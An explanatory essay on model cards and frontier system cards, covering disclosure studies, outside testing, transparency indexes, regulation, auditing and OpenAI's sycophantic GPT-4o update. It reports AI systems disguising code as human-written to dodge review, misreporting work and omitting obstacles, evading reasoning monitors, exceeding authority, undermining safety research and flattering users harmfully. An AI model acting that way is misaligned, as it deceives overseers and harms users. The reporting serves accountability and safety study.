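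Cards have since become more common. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found a card file for 66 percent of about three million models in September 2026, but did not check the files' contents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 99.6 percent of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Three-quarters of those 500 had some safety-related content, and about a fifth had an acceptable use policy. But the safety content was often a general disclaimer that a model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how the model was tested or when it had failed.

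Outside the most popular models, risk information is rare and repetitive. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) looked at 450,000 cards from July 2024 and found that only 14 percent mentioned risks. Of those, 96 percent had risk text identical to that of another card. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) gives similar figures for about 98,000 models: 17 percent had recorded limitations and 10 percent had a safety risk assessment. Its figures are probably too low, because the extraction software found no statements of intended use, though many cards have one.

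Inconsistent headings make such statements hard to find and to compare across models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in a sample of 100 cards, including 97 for usage information alone. More than 90 percent of these cards covered the model's design, computing needs and test results. About 65 percent mentioned safety testing, about 60 percent bias, and about 20 percent interpretability, meaning how to understand why the model gives a particular answer. These rates are higher than those from the mass counts partly because even a superficial mention counted. Few cards treated safety or bias in any depth.

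*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked only ten cards, but against 43 ethical requirements drawn from 26 guidelines and three documentation frameworks. Five cards that earlier studies had praised together met 13 of the requirements, and five for models then trending on Hugging Face together met 11. None of the ten covered explainability, and they contained almost nothing on fairness. A developer who filled in every section of the original template could still leave out more than half of the requirements, because the template covers only 20. Some omissions matter less than others, since a small research model hardly needs a procedure for liability claims. All ten cards described their data, training or results, and Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may treat cards as marketing.

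Developers have reasons not to disclose their models' faults. A frank list may put users off, and it can help an offender choose a model with weak safeguards. The law seldom requires such disclosure. The European Union's AI Act has required documentation for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the developer of a free open-source model needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. In more than five million cards, discussions and change records on Hugging Face, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found only about 1,500 that explicitly mentioned the Act. The statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible for it and seldom how anyone had achieved it.

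### Why more downloads do not mean safer use

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. They took 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them. Each took about 40 minutes and ran to about 600 words. The team published 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. It used 92 similar models, whose cards it left alone, as a control group:

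*effect = change in downloads for models given a card − change for the control models*

In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval: about 11 to 48 percent), while the control group showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2 percent for models with new cards and 2.4 percent for the controls, so the cards had no visible effect. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. That explanation is weak, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving and the control models went through the same holiday. With so few models, the large rise in the second batch could be largely due to chance.

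Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that people used the models more safely. Suppose 300 people download a model each week, including 50 whose purposes it doesn't suit. A new card's warnings deter those 50, and its clear instructions attract 100 others, so downloads rise to 350. If the card had only the instructions and attracted 50 people, downloads would also rise to 350, but the 50 people with unsuitable purposes would still use the model. A card with excellent warnings and no instructions would reduce downloads and look like a failure by this measure. To test safety, researchers would have to count the people who used a model for something its card ruled out, both before and after the card appeared.

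Popular models have fuller cards, but neither need cause the other, since a large company has both the staff to write a long card and the fame to attract downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, though the 18 were about twice as long as a typical popular card. Within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found that download numbers explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such terms, while those for the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

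### Whether cards change what practitioners do

Rao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on readers. They built a program that drafts a risk report for a model from similar models' cards and 649 recorded AI incidents. They first asked 50 developers to write a message asking a manager to approve a chatbot that would help screen job applicants. Each developer did the task using the risk sections of an ordinary card and again using the program's report, and 74 percent preferred the report.

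In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for a media task. They gave better reasons for their choice and decided more cautiously when they had the fuller reports, which suggests that a card's contents can affect a decision. But the tasks were invented, the researchers were testing their own program, and every participant had some document to read, so the studies cannot show what difference an ordinary card makes compared with none.

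*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) describes interviews with 30 people who tried ordinary model cards and interactive ones that let them explore the model's behaviour. The interactive cards helped them understand the model and what it meant for their work. The researchers still concluded that documentation can prompt ethical thinking but not replace it.

Writing a card may prompt such thinking too. In a trial reported in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), developers considered context and ethical concerns more deliberately when a tool nudged them to fill in a card while they built a model. Without such a nudge, writing a card can become routine. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Widder interviewed 75 people who work with technology, including developers, researchers and activists. When asked which tasks felt like a chore, they most often named the paperwork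 for releasing a system, which often included a model card. One engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for a single product, and the team then gave her the job every time.

This evidence is thin. The studies of readers were small and used artificial tasks, and none of this research compared harm from products whose builders had a good card with harm from products whose builders had none.

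### The objection that cards favour what can be counted

Widder's main criticism is about whose knowledge counts. One engineer he interviewed disliked his organisation's card template because two people could answer its questions differently. The engineer's team was building software to calculate the answers, and he was not sure a person was needed at all. Widder thinks this defeats the purpose, because disagreements about how a model might hurt someone are worth having. He argues that as companies come to accept ethics in the form of numbers, they find it easier to dismiss concerns based on personal experience.

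His clearest example comes from virtual reality rather than model cards. A developer, the only woman of colour on her team, asked to let users change the colour of the white hands that the software displayed. She cited papers on the benefits of diversity, then described how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. The company replied that nobody had asked for the feature, and made the hands grey.

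The case supports only part of Widder's argument. The developer did offer outside evidence, and it failed too. When the company said "nobody," it meant no paying customers, so commercial priorities were as much of an obstacle as a preference for numbers. A model card with a section for personal testimony would probably not have changed the decision.

Defenders of cards can reply that even an imperfect record gives outsiders something to examine. If a card claims that a model works for everyone, a journalist can test the claim and a customer can complain about it. The smile detector's card shows that nobody tested it on different skin types, and a critic can use that admission without knowing anything else about the model. Widder accepts much of this. He calls the documentation of disparities crucial and notes that witnesses cited *Gender Shades* before the US Congress. He wants people who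 publish measurements to state what their numbers don't cover and to direct readers to those with experience of the harm.

The reply is convincing when a card makes a specific claim or admits a specific gap. It is much weaker when the card contains a vague disclaimer copied from another model, because critics have nothing to test.

### Who checks a card, and what happens when the model changes

The developer normally writes the card, and nobody has to review it before it appears. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and they doubted that a standard format would prevent misleading cards in the near term. They therefore recommended using cards alongside outside audits and better ways for users to report problems. Of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues read, only one reported an audit.

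Outsiders would also struggle to check the test scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing software and other sources. It checked whether the results included the basic settings another tester would need, such as the limit on answer length, since a model that runs out of room halfway through a calculation will get it wrong. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

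For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and independent testers had reported on, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the independent entries contained 17 percent of them on average. For 98.2 percent of all pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had scored a model on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in about half of the cases. Readers of a card with a single score therefore can't tell how much the score might change if another organisation ran the test.

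Even an accurate card can soon be out of date. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers seldom revise the documentation after changing a model's training or safeguards. Anyone can also download a typical model from Hugging Face, train it further on their own data and upload the result under a new name. The card is a separate text file, which the new developer may rewrite, copy or leave out. A copied card still gives the original model's test results, even though further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

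Model cards and licences can also omit restrictions on use. Chae and colleagues found that 61 percent of the top 500 models have permissive licences, which let people modify and redistribute a model for almost any purpose. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, whose models make up 19 percent of the 500, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Developers also rarely disclose that they trained a model on another model's answers, so users cannot tell which behaviours came from the other model.

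The smile detector has a small version of this problem. Its developers trained the network to recognise faces before training it to detect smiles, but the only training data they list is CelebA. If the earlier training used other photographs, readers can't tell whose faces they showed.

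## System cards for frontier models: the Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6.2 cards

A model card suits a smile detector because the model does only one thing, so its developers can list the sensible uses in a few lines. No developer can do that for a chatbot that people use for tax returns, love letters and computer code. OpenAI published what it called system cards for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. These still covered limitations, but much of the space went to how people might misuse the product and what the company had done to stop them.

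The documents have also become much longer. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to be one or two pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, has more than 300 pages.

### What a 2026 card contains

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two forms of the same trained network. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It gave Mythos 5, without the relevant filters, to a small number of vetted partners. A test of one form may therefore be weak evidence about the other. Anthropic states which form it used for each test.

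The Claude Mythos 5 card begins with the dangers covered by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for deciding what protections a model needs. Anthropic concluded that the model could help make known chemical or biological weapons but fell short of its threshold for new weapons. It called the second conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Later chapters cover hacking ability, harmful requests, child safety, political bias, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read.

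The longest chapter, about 120 pages, covers alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers and users intend. Anthropic tested whether the model deceives people, exceeds its instructions or undermines safety research. Tests on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders take up about five pages. The card ends with about 30 pages on whether the model might have welfare of its own and more than 50 on its abilities.

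Some of the most useful passages describe mistakes the model made while being used inside Anthropic. In one case, it tried to present its code as written by a human to avoid a second review. In another, it reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It describes their dangerous abilities, their safeguards and how the company uses them internally. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of the results by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that both models reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement,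 the ability to advance AI research.

OpenAI included several unflattering results in the card's highlights. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting such results plainly but doubts that its safeguards would be enough "if it mattered most".

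### Which claims outsiders can check

The claims in a card differ in how much a reader has to take on trust.

| Basis for the claim | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access can test it | Fable 5's scores on public benchmarks | Safety filters interfere with the tests |
| A named outside organisation tested it | METR on AI research, the UK AI Security Institute on hacking and alignment, Gray Swan on prompt injection | The developer controls access and often influences what the tester may publish |
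| The reader has the company's word | Training data, tests on private data, readings of the model's internal activity | Outsiders lack the material |

Even public benchmarks were awkward to run on Fable 5. When its filters detected a sensitive topic, Anthropic's apps passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered. Most testers connected their own software directly to the model, where the same filters caused a refusal unless the tester had set up Opus as a fallback.

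Suppose a test has 100 questions and the filters react to 20 of them. Fable 5 answers the other 80 and gets 72 right, or 90 percent. If Opus answers the remaining 20 and gets 12 right, the pair scores 84 percent. If the tester counts the 20 refusals as failures, the score is 72 percent. All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

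OpenAI had a good reason to keep some of its test material private. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an internal test of whether the model could predict the results of biology experiments. The test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorised the answers, but keeping them secret also prevents anyone else from repeating the test. Commercial secrecy is harder to justify to a reader worried about safety. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose its new models' parameter counts, architecture, training data or training methods.

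Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's story about the disguised code, but they have more reason to believe it than a favourable score from a private test, because it makes the company look bad. Risk ratings in words are harder to use. In June Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". In September it wrote in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. Readers cannot tell from these summaries whether the company thought the danger had grown since June.

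Companies also make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Nineteen days later it corrected the scores on a set of health questions because it had set the test up incorrectly. OpenAI (2026) recorded the correction in a public change log, something few developers on Hugging Face would keep.

### The Simula analysis

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, produced the most systematic outside reading of the Anthropic card. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models.

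Simula concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to ordinary customers. The conclusion does not mean that anyone had tried and obtained different numbers. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

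Its more serious criticism was that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers gave three examples:

- In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.
- The model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection.
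- The model handled conversations about self-harm less well.

The criticism is strongest for safety research. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the level of misaligned behaviour low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The card's two-page executive summary gives much the same judgement and does not mention the sevenfold increase, so a reader who stopped there would not know to look for it. The ratio alone doesn't show how serious the increase is, since it could mean a rise from 1 task in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000 or from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10.

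The evidence on prompt injection is mixed. Anthropic reported the best result yet on a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. But Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use, so it did worse than one of its predecessors. Anthropic's headline and Simula's complaint can both be accurate because they refer to different tests.

Anthropic acknowledged the decline in self-harm performance in its executive summary, though only after saying that the models performed much like earlier ones. It added that changes to the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely fixed the problem. A firm that builds a companion app on the same model writes its own instructions, so it would not automatically get those changes.

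Simula also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic had already replaced it by the time the analysis appeared. The card's change log for 11 June, two days after release, describes a new safeguard that sends requests for help developing rival frontier models to an Opus model. Users of Anthropic's apps can see which model answered. This disclosure matters for outside testing as well as for users, because a tester unaware of the hidden reduction would have recorded the wrong score for the model.

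Simula rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for the information it gave about how its models compared with others and about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. Even on these topics, the researchers noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details it used to give. They found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed declines in safety comparable to those of Mythos 5. The pattern continued with the next release, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI reported was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

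### An outside test that changed a safeguard

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra while OpenAI could still change it. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October, reported their first findings on 30 October, and received updated versions on 6 November. They delivered a final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

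OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also puts separate filters around it. SecureBio received several versions, including one with the biological filters turned off, so that it could test the refusal training by itself. This version refused only about 2 percent of a set of requests for help with one hazardous task. Earlier OpenAI models at the same stage had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the set, even without the filters.

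Ordinary users were probably not exposed to this weakness, because every version with full safeguards refused the requests throughout. But as SecureBio points out, someone might find a way around the filters, or OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers, and either would leave only the inner layer.

The episode is good evidence that outside testing can improve a product. SecureBio chose its own methods, found a specific problem and reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it within a week. The episode is weaker evidence that the fix works on other requests, because OpenAI knew which behaviour had failed when it made the new version, and the new version's perfect score was on the same requests.

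### Transparency scores and safety grades

Individual cards are hard to compare, so several groups score companies on what they disclose. Since 2023, a team of academic researchers has compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to about 41.

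| Edition | Average score | Companies scored | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | Public material the researchers collected |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | Reports the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 41 | 13 | Company reports for seven, researchers' own collection for six |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new procedure. Companies that prepared reports for the researchers published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. This benefited the public, but it mainly shows what companies will disclose when asked.

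The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers also revised the 100 items. Suppose a company satisfies 50 items, and the researchers then replace 20 of the 100. If the company satisfied 15 of the old items but satisfies only 5 of the new ones, its score drops to 40, even though it still discloses everything it did before.

The list of companies also changed, and one newcomer, Elon Musk's xAI, scored only 14. But newcomers cannot explain the whole decline, because established companies also lost points: Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. The clearest evidence of growing secrecy comes from items that stayed the same. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

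The 2025 score is better evidence about that year than about a trend. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually reported evaluations but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. IBM scored 95, so near-complete disclosure is possible for at least one company, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and competes differently from OpenAI or Anthropic.

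The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they disclose, because a transparent company can still be careless. The institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, gave seven experts evidence about nine companies and averaged the experts' grades. In the July edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

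OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers. The weaknesses were in what happens after a test. Even the fuller safety policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group. The panel could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold.

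The grades are expert opinions, and the panel chose how to weigh the evidence. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades predate the Mythos 5 card and the most striking case so far of a company acting on its own test results.

### Tests that stopped a release, and releases that did not wait

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two kinds of test. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes these as tests of whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it accurately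 reported its actions. An agent with both faults might delete files without permission and then omit the deletion from its summary.

OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to put into ChatGPT within weeks, and it publicly gave an embarrassing reason. This counts against some critics' view that safety testing mainly shields companies from blame. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company but argues that a private business should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

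Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and acknowledged in its system card that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new fault may have been much smaller, or OpenAI may have judged that its other safeguards made up for it. Without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the existing standard or OpenAI changed it.

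Other releases had no card. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. The case of Google's Deep Think, a setting that gives its Gemini model more time to reason, is more complicated. Brittney Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its policy to run new evaluations after any "material increase in performance".

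In response to questions from the Midas Project, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had tested the update further and found it safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people used a frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

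A published card can also reveal a broken rule without leading to any consequences. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity. The company wrote in the card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, while Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought it was clear. No independent body was responsible for settling the question before release.

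Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has described the pressure behind such disputes. Under the original version, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have had to slow down while competitors continued. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause.

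### What the law requires

Publishing a card used to be voluntary. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially change an existing one. They may include it in a system card. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) explains that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

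| Rule | In force from | Main duties of large developers | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
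| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of the most powerful models | Independent evaluation, with exceptions |

Companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories send their reports to a regulator, so they can include details that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish. The American laws rely more on public disclosure. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* points out that SB 53 neither bans the release of a dangerous model nor creates a dedicated regulator. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have banned some releases and required audits. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois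 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

All these rules leave much of the content to the companies. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. The detailed commitments stayed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not legally binding. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions.

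### The case for outside auditing

A longer card would still leave readers relying on the company's word, because some details would help attackers or competitors and others mean little to readers without technical training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent experts examine confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do for a company's finances. Auditors would examine the models, training processes and internal decisions, and interview staff. They would check the company's claims and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry standards.

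The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. The second gives them more confidential information and extends the audit to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

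Such an audit would have helped in several of the disputes above. An auditor with access to Google's records could have established which model Deep Think used. One who had seen OpenAI's test results could have compared GPT-6.1 with GPT-6.2 and, without publishing the tests, reported whether the company had applied the same standard to both.

An auditor that depends on OpenAI for its income may hesitate to fail it, and a company may look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and want a public body to supervise them. They also want each finding to lapse when the facts behind it change, because a company can alter a system's instructions or filters the day after an audit.

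Gallagher accepts the need for audits but thinks they would achieve little if companies continued to write the standards. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably pass it, because in her view Anthropic designed the document to be easy to satisfy. In American accounting, an independent board supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules that companies must follow. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has defended SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules, arguing that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the technical rules. She favours a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which the government would decide what outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to work out how to achieve and check them.

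## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a harm the tests did not measure

Auditors who check a company against its own standards will miss any harm that the standards leave out. In April 2025 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, through its usual checks and got good results. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

### Why a flattering answer gets a good rating

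*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or reassure its user more than the facts justify. Suppose a woman sends her sister a message telling her never to call again because she forgot the woman's birthday, then asks a chatbot if she did the right thing. A sycophantic chatbot might congratulate her on finally putting herself first. A less sycophantic one might say that being forgotten hurts, ask whether it has happened before, and suggest ringing her sister before the message does lasting damage.

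She is angry, so the first answer is nicer to read, and she gives it a thumbs-up. Nobody will ask her to change her rating if the sisters are still not speaking at Christmas. A company that collects millions of these ratings learns what people liked at the moment of reading. That is useful for a question about a broken spreadsheet, because the user soon finds out whether the answer works.

### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

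OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, a brief post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the training and the decision to release the update.

In this kind of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

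A simplified formula shows how this can happen:

*reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user approval*

Here *w* is the weight given to approval. Suppose the frank answer about the sister scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.1, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.64, although its score on the main signal is still lower. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

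In testing, the new model generally scored well on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

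The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that had probably helped cause it. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before release measured it. The company also asks experienced employees to talk to each new model, and some of them said this one felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Because the automated tests and A/B results were good, OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the people who had used the model.

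OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. Del Valle, in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman*, notes that less than 48 hours after announcing the update, OpenAI's chief executive admitted the model was too sycophantic.

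Late on Sunday OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update had fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

### A missing test or the wrong target?

On one reading, OpenAI lacked a test for flattery and needed to add one. Microsoft and IBM had reduced their face-analysis errors after an audit measured them, and a company could presumably reduce flattery in the same way.

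On the other reading, the fault lay in OpenAI's training goal. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly to win approval, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. A new test might suppress the most obvious flattery, but as long as approval remained a goal, flattery would probably return or take a form the test did not detect, as critics of optimisation-mode responses would expect.

The first reading does not fully fit OpenAI's own account of the decision, because the company had a warning and released the model anyway. A sycophancy score would have given the uneasy testers a measurement to compare with the other results, but managers would still have had to act on it. OpenAI seems to have understood this, because it promised both to add sycophancy tests and to let personality problems block a release on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests looked good. In 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1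 Astra because the model was deceptive and exceeded its authority, which suggests that OpenAI came to treat behaviour as a serious reason not to release a model.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it can still miss harm, since the woman in the example might be happy with her chatbot for years and never speak to her sister again.

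### Later measurements

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best evidence for the first reading. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed test messages (lower is better) | Change in real use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
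| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 | 69% less common for free users, 75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | not reported |

The results from real use are more persuasive than those from prepared messages because they come from the deployed system. But they were preliminary, and both kinds of result depend on OpenAI's definition of a sycophantic answer. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz welcomed the reduction in sycophancy but worried that punishing flattery a grader can recognise would eventually teach models to use flattery that people don't notice.

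In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added new test sets for sensitive conversations, including one on emotional reliance. The company said its general method was to define a problem, measure it, check the approach with experts, reduce the risk and repeat. Georgetown Law (2025) questioned whether this was an adequate answer to harms that the company already acknowledged. The method can lower a score, but it does not by itself change how much the company values user approval.

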